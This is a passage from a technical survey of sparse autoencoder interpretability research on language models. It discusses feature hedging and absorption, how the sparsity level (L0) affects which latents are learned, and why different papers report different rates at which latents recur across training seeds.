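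### Narrow dictionaries have the opposite fault

Absorption grows with dictionary width, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrower dictionaries have more hedging, in which the latent for one feature takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent.

The same example shows why. Suppose now that the dictionary has only one latent, with direction *d* of length one, and ignore the biases. The best activation for an input *x* is the dot product of *d* and *x*, and the expected squared error if *d* is at an angle θ from *p* towards *c* is

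$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

A latent that represents only the general feature has θ = 0 and an error of 0.20. The error reaches its minimum of 0.10 when tan θ = 1/2, which gives *d* = (2*p* + *c*)/√5. Mixing in some of the specific feature halves the error, so the reconstruction term alone is enough to produce hedging. A penalty on the number of active latents would not prevent this, because the latent is active on the same 50% of tokens in both cases and L0 is unchanged.

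In the trained version of this experiment, Chanin and colleagues made the general feature present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on a fifth of those. The latent's cosine similarity with the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the general one. The calculation above gives a ratio of 0.24 for these frequencies.

Hedging can occur between correlated features even when neither implies the other. If the features tend to occur together but the correlation is weak, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent hedging, because mixing them makes the latent active more often. If they tend to exclude each other, the latent picks up a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't help. In both cases, the SAE separated the features when it had enough latents for both.

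To look for hedging in language models, the researchers took trained SAEs, added 64 new latents and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. If an old latent had been hedging, part of its direction should move to a new latent that represents the missing feature. For an SAE with *M* old latents, where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between old latent *i*'s decoder directions in the two versions, they define the hedging degree as

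$$h = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Bigl(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\Delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\Delta_i\rVert\Bigr).$$

Here $P_{\text{new}}$ projects the difference onto the span of the new decoder directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects it onto the span of 64 random directions.

They measured this at widths from 128 to 65,536. The hedging degree was much higher in narrow dictionaries, especially at 4,096 latents or fewer, and never reached zero. L0 had a minor effect. In a separate case study, they added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to respond to CSS stylesheets. Among the original latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

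The case study fits the theory well, but the trend with width is harder to interpret. The hedging degree is an average over all old latents, and 64 new latents can affect a large share of 128 old ones but only a small share of 65,536. Some of the decline with width would therefore occur even if each missing feature affected the same number of old latents at every width. Random directions are also as lenient a baseline here as for decoder cosines, which could explain part of the hedging that remains in the widest dictionaries.

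Widening the dictionary can turn hedging into absorption. When a specific feature has no latent of its own, the general latent includes part of it, which reduces the reconstruction error. Once the specific feature has its own latent, sparsity favours switching the general one off when the specific one fires. Chanin and colleagues find that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption but more hedging, because their smaller subsets of latents behave like narrow dictionaries. There may be no width that avoids both faults, because common features get their own latents at much smaller widths than rare ones do.

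### Matching can miss the difference

These faults affect what it means for a latent to recur. In the example, compare the dictionary with separate latents to the one with absorption:

| | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latents | 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Specific latents | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

Every value is above 0.7, so both latents would count as shared even under Paulo and Belrose's rule, which requires both the encoders and the decoders to match. Yet one general latent fires on every token with the general feature, while the other fails to fire on 40% of them.

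Real cases can be even harder to detect. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if absorption removes a fraction φ of a general latent's energy, its activation similarity to the intact latent is √(1 − φ). An S latent that loses 5% of its energy this way would still have a similarity of 0.97. The absorbing latent's decoder may hardly change either. If the 0.12 cosine in the "short" example measures how much of the letter the latent contains, removing the letter would leave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the original. In principle, optimal transport can reveal the difference. In a simplified problem involving only the four latents, the best plan without the KL term sends exactly the fraction φ from the intact general latent to the absorbing one.

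Comparing decoders across widths can give a different result from comparing encoders. The hedging latent and the general latent in the absorbed dictionary have a decoder cosine of 0.89 but an encoder cosine of only 0.32, because one encoder adds the specific feature and the other subtracts it. A researcher who compares only decoders would conclude that the latent recurs at the greater width, even though it no longer fires on the tokens where it used to be most active.

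Changing the seed doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, because the training objective stays the same. Two runs that both learn a "short" latent may well both learn an S latent that doesn't fire on "short". The S latent would then recur with the same gap, so comparing the runs wouldn't reveal it. If only one run learns a "short" latent, the S latents will differ on that word, but the usual similarity scores will hardly change. Finding the gap requires testing the S latent directly, for example on a list of words that start with S.

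## Does the sparsity level change which features are found?

Absorption becomes more common as L0 falls, so what a latent represents depends on L0 as well as width. Researchers therefore need a way to choose L0. Song and colleagues point out that they can't choose it by minimizing reconstruction error, because that error keeps falling as L0 rises.

Researchers usually treat the choice of sparsity level as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. They plot error against L0 for several types of SAE and prefer the type with the lowest curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that these plots can mislead, because when L0 is too low an SAE can reduce its error by making its latents worse.

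### Two features, one active latent

Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions *a* and *b*, both of length one. The table compares two dictionaries, each with two latents, only one of which can be active on any token. For simplicity, each encoder uses the same directions as its decoder, and there are no biases.

| Token contains | Share of tokens | Squared error with latents *a* and *b* | Squared error with latents (2*a* + *b*)/√5 and *b* |
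|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 15% | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 10% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Mixing some of B into A's latent halves the error. Mixing some of A into B's latent instead, which gives latents *a* and (*a* + 2*b*)/√5, does equally well, and every other dictionary does worse. If both latents could be active at once, the correct dictionary would have no error. The dictionary with B mixed into A's latent would still have some, because removing the unwanted *b* from a token with only A would require a negative activation.

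Hedging produces the same compromise because one of the features has no latent. Here, both features have latents, but the SAE can't use both on the same token.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for TopK SAEs of this simple form. If some inputs contain more than *k* features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In their example, A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on 40%, and B never occurs alone. The error is 0.40 with separate latents and 0.154 with a 60:40 mixture. But a dictionary with one latent for A and another for A and B together, which is absorption, would have no error at those frequencies. A low L0 can therefore favor either mixing or absorption over the correct dictionary.

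### Below and above the true L0

To test the theory, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial activations. They knew the average number of features present per input, which they call the true L0. The smallest test had five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five.

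They then initialized another SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature's direction, but none of each other's directions. When the correlation was negative, this component was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a negative component of the "Harry Potter" direction, because the two seldom occur together.

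Uncorrelated features did not mix, which is not quite what the proof predicts. In the simplified SAE, a latent gains from including a positive amount of any feature that the limit on L0 sometimes leaves out while the latent is active, even if the two features are independent. The decoder bias, which the proof omits, probably explains the difference. The bias can add the average missing amount for every input, so a latent only has to correct for a feature being missing more or less often than usual when the latent is active.

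A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all the features correctly. At 18, it learned many of them, but some latents mixed several features. At 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were especially bad. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary when it was also limited to an L0 of 5. Comparing dictionaries by plotting error against L0 would therefore favour the wrong one.

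Starting training with too low an L0 also caused lasting errors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, whereas the SAE recovered the correct features when they lowered it from 20 to 11. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) had already recommended starting high, for a different reason. Its schedule for images of handwritten digits lowered *k* from 100 to 15 because starting at 15 could leave many units unused and untrained.

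The best L0 also depends on width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present on an input, though some hedging remained. Comparing two widths at the same L0 therefore may not isolate the effect of width, because that L0 could suit the narrow dictionary and be too low for the wide one.

### Estimating the right L0 for a language model

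Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, or whether it has one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain some of the same extra feature, their directions become more alike. The proposed diagnostic is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of the *M* latents in one dictionary:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\cos(d_i, d_j)\bigr|.$$

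In the test with 50 features, this was lowest at the true L0. The minimum stayed at roughly the same L0 when the researchers represented the 50 features in 40 dimensions, which made the feature directions overlap.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best near that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, where each classifier can use only a few latents. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimated the correct L0 at about 200 to 250.

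Most public SAEs are well below that. Of those listed on Neuronpedia with a known L0, most are under 100. The Gemma Scope dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used for stitching come from the same layer and have an L0 of just over 40. Gemma Scope also has some dictionaries with an L0 above 200 at that layer, but no L0 training target in Gemma Scope 2 is that high.

The rise in $c_{\text{dec}}$ shows that the dictionaries change a great deal at low L0, but it is weaker evidence that these SAEs have too low an L0, because correlated features aren't the only possible cause. Absorption would have the same effect, since the latents for "short" and other words starting with S would all contain some of the S direction. $c_{\text{dec}}$ also works best as a diagnostic when the true features are nearly perpendicular, and related features in a language model may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso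 consider it better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best one. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, for instance, the curve is almost flat over a wide range of L0.

The classification results are more independent evidence, and *Shaped SAEs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its new type of SAE did best on classification tasks at *k* = 320, the highest of four values tested, although 320 was not always best on SAEBench. But the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were most accurate at an L0 of 100 or less. The best L0 evidently depends on the task and on whether it needs one latent or several.

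Tests based on automatic descriptions also support a lower L0. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that latents became harder to describe as *k* rose from 10 to 160. This does not contradict the evidence of mixing, because these tests usually check whether a description predicts when a latent is active, not what its decoder direction adds to the reconstruction. A latent could be active on the right tokens while its decoder direction mixes several features, which would matter to anyone using it to steer the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixing helps explain why steering with SAEs often disappoints.

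A single L0 may not suit the whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma 2 2B seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed. The number of features also varies from token to token, but a TopK SAE activates a fixed number of latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that a new latent can therefore become active only if another switches off. If "yellow shovel" activates a latent for yellow, it has to lose one that "shovel" had, although the object is no less a shovel.

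Artificial benchmarks cannot be used to find the true L0 of a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) has 16,384 known features and a true L0 of 34, but its designers determined that L0 when they chose how often each feature occurs.

### Agreement between seeds falls as L0 rises

If a higher L0 produced cleaner latents, one might expect seeds to agree more. In TopK SAEs they agree less. Gerasimov and colleagues varied *k* in SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 7 of GPT-2 and found:

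| *k* | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

When *k* rises from 32 to 80, the share of unstable latents more than doubles, and the share in between, which reappear in some seeds but not nearly all, grows from 32.8% to 38.3%. Lack of training probably doesn't explain this, because each latent is active two and a half times as often on average at *k* = 80. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active latents leaves fewer choices that depend on the seed.

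When Paulo and Belrose raised *k* on Pythia-160M, the overlap between seeds fell, and so did the average cosine between matched latents. They conclude that absorption is probably not the main reason seeds disagree, since absorption is more common at low L0, where agreement is higher.

The trend toward more disagreement at higher L0 is much weaker for JumpReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs with L0 of 29, 58 and 93, and the stable share fell only from 62.4% to 60.2%. The unstable share also fell, from 4.9% to 3.8%.

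One possible reason is that TopK has to use all *k* latents, even if the last few add little, and seeds could easily differ in which latents they use for those last few. JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active latents, so it can settle at a level that suits the data. In the artificial tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, its L0 stayed close to the true value over a wide range of penalties. But letting the number vary between tokens is not enough to remove the problem. BatchTopK does this, and its latents were no more stable than those of TopK at *k* = 64.

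### A dictionary can recur and still be wrong

Song and colleagues suggest choosing *k* by measuring agreement between seeds. They argue that too high a *k* makes the SAE select among near-duplicate latents and too low a *k* leads to inconsistent representations, so agreement should be highest in between. To test the effect of a wrong *k*, they generated data with 40 features, exactly 8 of them present on each input, and trained SAEs with 40 latents. The learned dictionaries matched the true one best at *k* = 8, and the match worsened quickly below 8 and more slowly above it. They recommend erring slightly high when in doubt, at about 1.2 to 1.5 times the estimated true value.

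This experiment is weaker support for their suggestion than it looks. It measures how well each dictionary matches the true features, not how well dictionaries from different seeds match each other. The activations also had only 8 dimensions, so almost any 8 of the directions could combine to give any input if negative coefficients were allowed. The best *k* therefore equaled both the number of dimensions and the number of features present, and the experiment can't show which of the two determined it. The larger test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoids this problem because its true L0 of 11 was far below its 100 dimensions, so it is better evidence that an SAE recovers known features best at the true L0.

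On language models, agreement is highest at a much lower L0 than the one $c_{\text{dec}}$ indicates. Song and colleagues tried values of *k* from 20 to 640, doubling each time. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, PW-MCC was highest at *k* = 20, the lowest value they tried, so the real peak could be lower. For TopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was highest at *k* = 80, well below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for the same layer. Song and colleagues' dictionaries also had twice as many latents as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, which should, if anything, require a higher L0.

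The two-feature example shows how both results could be right. The mixed dictionary has half the error of the correct one, so training favors it or its mirror image in every run. Two runs that learned the same version would agree perfectly, with a PW-MCC of 1. If one run learned the mirror image instead, both pairs of latents would still have a cosine similarity of 2/√5, or about 0.89. The usual threshold of 0.7 would count all the latents as shared, even though neither run had learned both features correctly.

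In the larger artificial tests, too, the mixing followed the correlations between features. Those correlations come from the data and do not change with the seed, so different runs may learn similar mixtures. Song and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean that *k* is too low.

The fall in stable latents between *k* = 32 and *k* = 80 doesn't show that 32 is the better setting. Some latents at *k* = 32 could be stable because the limit on active latents pushes every run towards the same mixture of features. Alternatively, 32 may already be enough for a dictionary of that size on GPT-2, and the extra active latents at *k* = 80 may mostly be unnecessary. Deciding between these explanations would require testing what the stable latents represent, for example by checking whether removing or adding one changes a single property of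 the model's output.

### Do the same latents appear at different L0?

The direct test is to match latents between dictionaries with the same width but different L0. Gemma Scope has suitable dictionaries, such as the five with 65K latents at layer 12, but no published study seems to have matched them.

*Mechanistic Permutability* comes closest to answering this. It matched latents between neighbouring layers at five L0 levels, and the matching worked best at an intermediate level. This shows that L0 affects how well latents match across layers, but it doesn't show whether a latent found at one L0 is also found at another.

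EleutherAI's sae_overlap repository would allow a cleaner test than Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all share a seed. A researcher could match the repository's *k* = 128 dictionary to each of its nine *k* = 32 dictionaries and compare the result with how well those nine match each other. If the *k* = 128 dictionary matched less well, the difference would be due to L0, although one dictionary at *k* = 128 is too few to show how much that result varies.

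Cosine similarity between decoders would also miss much of the mixing. If a latent at low L0 contained 20 unrelated features, each with a weight of 0.1, its cosine similarity with the clean version would still be √0.8, or about 0.89. The two would easily count as the same latent, but steering with the mixed one would also push the model along 20 unwanted directions. A comparison across L0 should therefore include activations and effects on the model.

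Another approach is to train one dictionary for many sparsity levels. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, call their version HierarchicalTopK. For each input, it reconstructs the activation from the single most active latent, then from the top two, and so on up to *K*. The loss is the average error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2,$$

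where $\hat{x}_j$ uses the *j* most active latents. The decoder directions are then the same at every L0 by construction.

On Gemma 2 2B, one such SAE with *K* = 128 reconstructed activations at least as well as separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at *k* = 32, 64 and 128. Its latents were about as easy to describe at an L0 of 128 as at 32, whereas ordinary TopK latents were harder to describe at 128. Lowering *k* in an already trained TopK SAE works less well. When Balagansky and colleagues ran SAEs trained at *k* = 128 with a smaller *k*, many more latents became active on fewer than one token in 100,000.

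HierarchicalTopK also improves agreement between seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, 71.6% of its latents were stable and 2.8% were unstable at an L0 of 64, compared with 52.2% stable for TopK. Its explained variance was slightly lower, at 0.876 compared with 0.892 for TopK.

But this greater stability may not mean cleaner latents. Every term in the loss with *j* below the true L0 rewards mixing features, and if the true L0 for Gemma's layer 12 is about 200, all 128 terms do so. Training HierarchicalTopK on artificial data with known, correlated features would show whether its latents recur because they match those features or because every seed learns the same mixtures.

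## How many latents recur when only the seed changes, and why do the counts differ?

Published estimates of the share of latents that recur range from less than a third to more than nine-tenths. The lowest come from Paulo and Belrose, who trained TopK SAEs on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the initial weights. Two of these SAEs, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of their latents under the strict matching rule, which uses both encoders and decoders. For SAEs with 131K latents on Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 30%.

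### From two seeds to nine

In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose inferred from the 42% that close to 60% of the learned features could depend on the seed. Two runs can't establish that, because a latent missing from the second run might turn up in a third. Paulo and Belrose also trained seven more SAEs, and the share of latents with no counterpart in any other run fell from about 58% with two SAEs to about 35% with nine.

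If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each of the eight other runs, only 1.3% (0.58⁸) would recur in none of them. The observed share is 35%, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. If that 35% never recur, the remaining 65% must recur about two-thirds of the time (0.42 / 0.65 = 0.65) to bring the overall rate to 42%.

The nine dictionaries together hold roughly 100,000 latents that appear in only one run (9 × 0.35 × 32,768), about three times as many as a single dictionary contains. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests some latents would stay unmatched even with many more seeds. However, eight points are too few to extrapolate from with much confidence, and a latent whose closest counterpart has a cosine similarity of 0.69 counts as unmatched.

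Gerasimov and colleagues also found that some GPT-2 latents almost always recur and others almost never do, but far fewer of theirs failed to recur. In their main set of 96 TopK SAEs, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, and only 10% of latents were unstable.

### Unmatched latents can still have good descriptions

To test whether a latent found in only one run corresponds to something a person could describe, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write a short description of every latent in two of their dictionaries, based on 40 examples of text that activate it. The model then used each description to distinguish 100 passages that activate the latent from 100 that do not. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8.

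Latents that recurred in more seeds had better descriptions on average, but many that appeared in only one seed also had descriptions that scored well. One of these responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, responds to short word fragments, often in other languages. Another responds to common words in formal and legal language, such as disclaimers and licences. Its description scored 0.91, but its partner, with a similarity of 0.27, responds to punctuation and short connecting words.

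Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run probably misses a number of interpretable features. This seems fair for patterns in the text, since a description that scores 0.9 evidently captures a regularity. It is less certain that the descriptions are precise, because a description as broad as "legal writing" could score well for a latent with a much narrower role if most of the passages that don't activate the latent come from unrelated text.

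### The earlier figures above 90%

Older work on GPT-2 had found much more agreement. Paulo and Belrose put it at over 90%, citing Leask and colleagues, who reported 94%, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). Both cited papers used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Braun and colleagues gave no percentage in their discussion of seeds, but they plotted each latent's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour in the other run and judged the two dictionaries similar. Their test was stricter in one respect, because changing the seed also changed the SAE's training text.

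Paulo and Belrose offer two reasons for the gap: the earlier dictionaries were narrower, and they used ReLU instead of TopK. The first does not fit Braun and colleagues' dictionaries well. Each started with 46,080 latents, compared with about 27,600 in Paulo and Belrose's own GPT-2 dictionaries at 36 latents per dimension. In the layer 6 dictionary that Braun and colleagues examined most closely, about 26,000 latents were still active after training.

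The second reason has better support. Paulo and Belrose trained several types of SAE on GPT-2 and found more overlap between seeds for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs. They still found more overlap for ReLU than for TopK when they controlled for sparsity.

The training objective can matter even more than the activation function. Braun and colleagues trained some ReLU SAEs to preserve the language model's output without requiring them to reconstruct the activations, and different seeds produced quite different latents. The latents were similar across seeds again when they added a penalty for changing the activations in later layers. Many sets of directions can evidently lead to the same output, and requiring the SAE to match activations rules out most of them.

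### A mean similarity of about 0.8

Song and colleagues are more hopeful than Paulo and Belrose, and argue that high consistency is achievable with the right choice of SAE and training. Their TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. The Pythia SAEs had 16,384 latents and were trained on the residual stream after layer 8, using 500 million tokens.

PW-MCC is a mean cosine, so a score of 0.82 does not mean that 82% of latents recur. Suppose that 60% of pairs have a cosine of 0.97 and the other 40% have a cosine of 0.45. The mean is

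$$0.6 \times 0.97 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.76,$$

which looks high even though two latents in five fall well short of 0.7.

Song and colleagues also sorted the matched pairs from two Pythia dictionaries into five ranges of cosine, which allows a rough estimate of the share of latents that recur with a cosine of at least 0.7. Of 16,383 pairs, 13,640 had a cosine of at least 0.58, so at most 83% reached 0.7. If the mean cosine for these two dictionaries was also 0.82, at least 54% reached 0.7, because with fewer the mean would be lower even if every pair were at the top of its range. Under that assumption, the share of recurring latents is between 54% and 83%, which is higher than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model.

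Converting Paulo and Belrose's result to a mean similarity leads to the same conclusion. Their encoder and decoder matchings agreed for at least 42% of latents. Those latents had an average similarity of 0.72 and the rest 0.33, so the overall mean was between 0.49 and 0.72. The two papers' results differ partly because they used different scores, and partly because the SAEs in one were more similar across seeds than those in the other.

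Several differences in set-up could contribute. Song and colleagues used half as many latents and a lower L0 (*k* = 20 against 32), and both changes raised overlap in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Song and colleagues also compared only the decoders. But they used a sixteenth as much training data, which should have lowered agreement. The site differs too, and its effect is hard to predict because Paulo and Belrose found that MLP latents overlap more than residual-stream latents in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia.

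The 0.82 is also a best case, because it comes from the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC. A *k* chosen for another purpose, such as good reconstruction, would probably give less agreement.

To check whether latents with similar directions behave similarly, Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe both latents in each sampled pair and rate the descriptions' similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the unmatched latents in these dictionaries respond to different things.

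### Rare latents agree less

Song and colleagues found that similarity rises with how often latents are active:

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Over 500 million training tokens, a latent in the first row is active about 50 to 1,200 times, so its direction may not have converged. But the first and last rows together contain only 1% of the pairs. If the latents in the first two rows agreed as well as those in the third, the overall mean would rise by less than 0.02. Rarity therefore explains little of the disagreement between these TopK dictionaries. Most of the disagreement comes from latents of ordinary frequency.

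Part of the trend may also come from how Song and colleagues measured frequency. They assigned each pair the lower of its two latents' frequencies. When the matching pairs two unrelated latents, one will often be much rarer, which puts the poor match in a lower-frequency row even if the other latent is common.

Paulo and Belrose avoided this problem by counting how often latents fire in a single SAE, and found a less regular pattern. The most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest had none. In between, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents that recurred in all eight. A latent's frequency therefore predicts poorly whether it will recur, except at the extremes.

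### The rankings contradict each other

The papers' results differ most on which type of SAE is most reproducible. The table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, at an L0 of about 60, alongside Song and colleagues' PW-MCC scores for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE type | Stable (GPT-2) | Unstable (GPT-2) | Explained variance (GPT-2) | PW-MCC (Pythia) | PW-MCC (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
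| ReLU with L1 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 | 0.474 | 0.572 |
| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| BatchTopK | 52.3% | 9.7% | 0.892 | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 | 0.818 | 0.790 |

The order on Pythia is the reverse of the order on GPT-2. Like Gerasimov and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose ranked ReLU above TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for Gated SAEs than for TopK, while Song and colleagues found less (0.737 on Pythia and 0.703 on Gemma).

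Worse reconstruction does not fully explain why ReLU latents were more stable than TopK latents on GPT-2. At an L0 of 91, the ReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.856, close to the TopK SAE's 0.862 at *k* = 32. Yet 76% of the ReLU latents were stable, compared with 62% for TopK, and 0.6% were unstable, compared with 5.3%. However, the ReLU SAE needed nearly three times as many active latents to reconstruct about as well.

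Which of two SAEs ranks higher can depend on whether they are compared by mean similarity or by the share of latents above a similarity threshold. It can also depend on the threshold chosen. On Qwen3-8B, Ghosh and colleagues matched SAEs trained on 50 million tokens to references trained on 500 million. BatchTopK had more matches than ReLU at a threshold of 0.5 (49% against 41%), but fewer at 0.7 (18% against 30%).

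This cannot account for the ReLU scores in the table. In Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, 81% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, so in an average run at least 77% of latents have a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or above. With a PW-MCC of 0.474, at most 68% of pairs can reach 0.7, even if all the others have a cosine of zero. The two groups' ReLU SAEs must therefore have differed in how well their latents matched across runs.

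**Matching rule.** Paulo and Belrose require the encoders to agree as well, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not, but both rank ReLU first, so the encoder requirement can't be what reverses the order. The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching can't explain the reversal either, since Paulo and Belrose match latents one to one, as Song and colleagues do.

**Width, site and training data.** Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries had the same width as Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, and both groups used the residual stream near the middle of a 12-layer model. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, and Gerasimov and colleagues trained on 1 billion. 500 million is probably enough for a ReLU SAE, because Braun and colleagues found good agreement on GPT-2 after about 410 million.

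Song and colleagues tuned each SAE type separately for PW-MCC, so the types do not have the same L0. This tuning should help every type, so it can't by itself explain why ReLU came last. But on Pythia, the best ReLU penalty was the strongest one they tried, so a stronger one might have done better. On Gemma, the best ReLU penalty was in the middle of the range, and ReLU still came last.

**Dead latents.** This is the most promising explanation. A latent that stops activating early in training gets no further signal from the reconstruction error and may keep a nearly random direction. PW-MCC gives it the same weight as any other latent. In a 768-dimensional model, two unrelated latents matched this way would have a cosine of about 0.15. If the live ReLU latents on Pythia agreed as well as the TopK latents do, the share *q* of dead latents needed to produce the observed score would satisfy

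$$0.15\,q + 0.82\,(1-q) = 0.474,$$

which gives *q* = 0.52.

It is not unusual for about half the latents in a ReLU SAE to be dead. In Braun and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries at layer 6 of GPT-2, 44% of latents were dead at an L0 of 69 and about 54% at an L0 of 43. Song and colleagues note that their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead and very rare latents than the other types, and that these lower the average. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, added a loss that trains inactive latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. Only 0.3% of their ReLU latents were unstable, so almost none can have kept a random direction.

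Dead latents would also help explain why JumpReLU scores 0.495 on Pythia but 0.741 on Gemma. The number of dead latents can vary widely with the model and training settings, whereas if JumpReLU were inherently prone to disagreement between seeds, that should show up on both models. Scoring only the live latents would test this. If about half of the ReLU latents on Pythia were dead, ReLU's score would match TopK's, but more than that would have to be dead for ReLU to score clearly higher, as it does on GPT-2.

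The difference could lie in the language models' activations, since two comparisons of SAE types in which ReLU did better used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. But Ghosh and colleagues found more strict matches for ReLU than for BatchTopK on Gemma, Pythia and Qwen, using the same range of L1 penalties as Song and colleagues. This seems to be evidence against the explanation.

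However, they varied the amount of data, not the seed, and their SAEs probably started from the same weights. In two of their three example pairs, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other), which would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. If the SAEs did start from the same weights, a latent that died early in both would barely change and would count as a near-perfect match. Dead latents could therefore raise the ReLU figures here, although they lower them in Song and colleagues' comparison.

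The evidence that ReLU SAEs agree better than TopK SAEs on GPT-2 is good, since two groups found it with different matching rules. For other models the ranking is unsettled. Nobody has yet shown how much of ReLU's poor score on Pythia and Gemma comes from dead latents, the models themselves, or details of the training recipe. For example, Song and colleagues did not fix the ReLU decoder directions at length one, and instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

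### Width does not always reduce agreement

Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds on Pythia-160M falls steadily as dictionaries get wider. They suggested, based on this and the low figure for Llama, that SAEs diverge as they scale up. Gerasimov and colleagues got more mixed results from TopK SAEs trained at three widths on three layers of each of three models. The table shows five of the nine layers.

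| Model and layer | Unstable at 16K | Unstable at 32K | Unstable at 65K | Stable at 16K | Stable at 32K | Stable at 65K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 47.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% |
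| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% |

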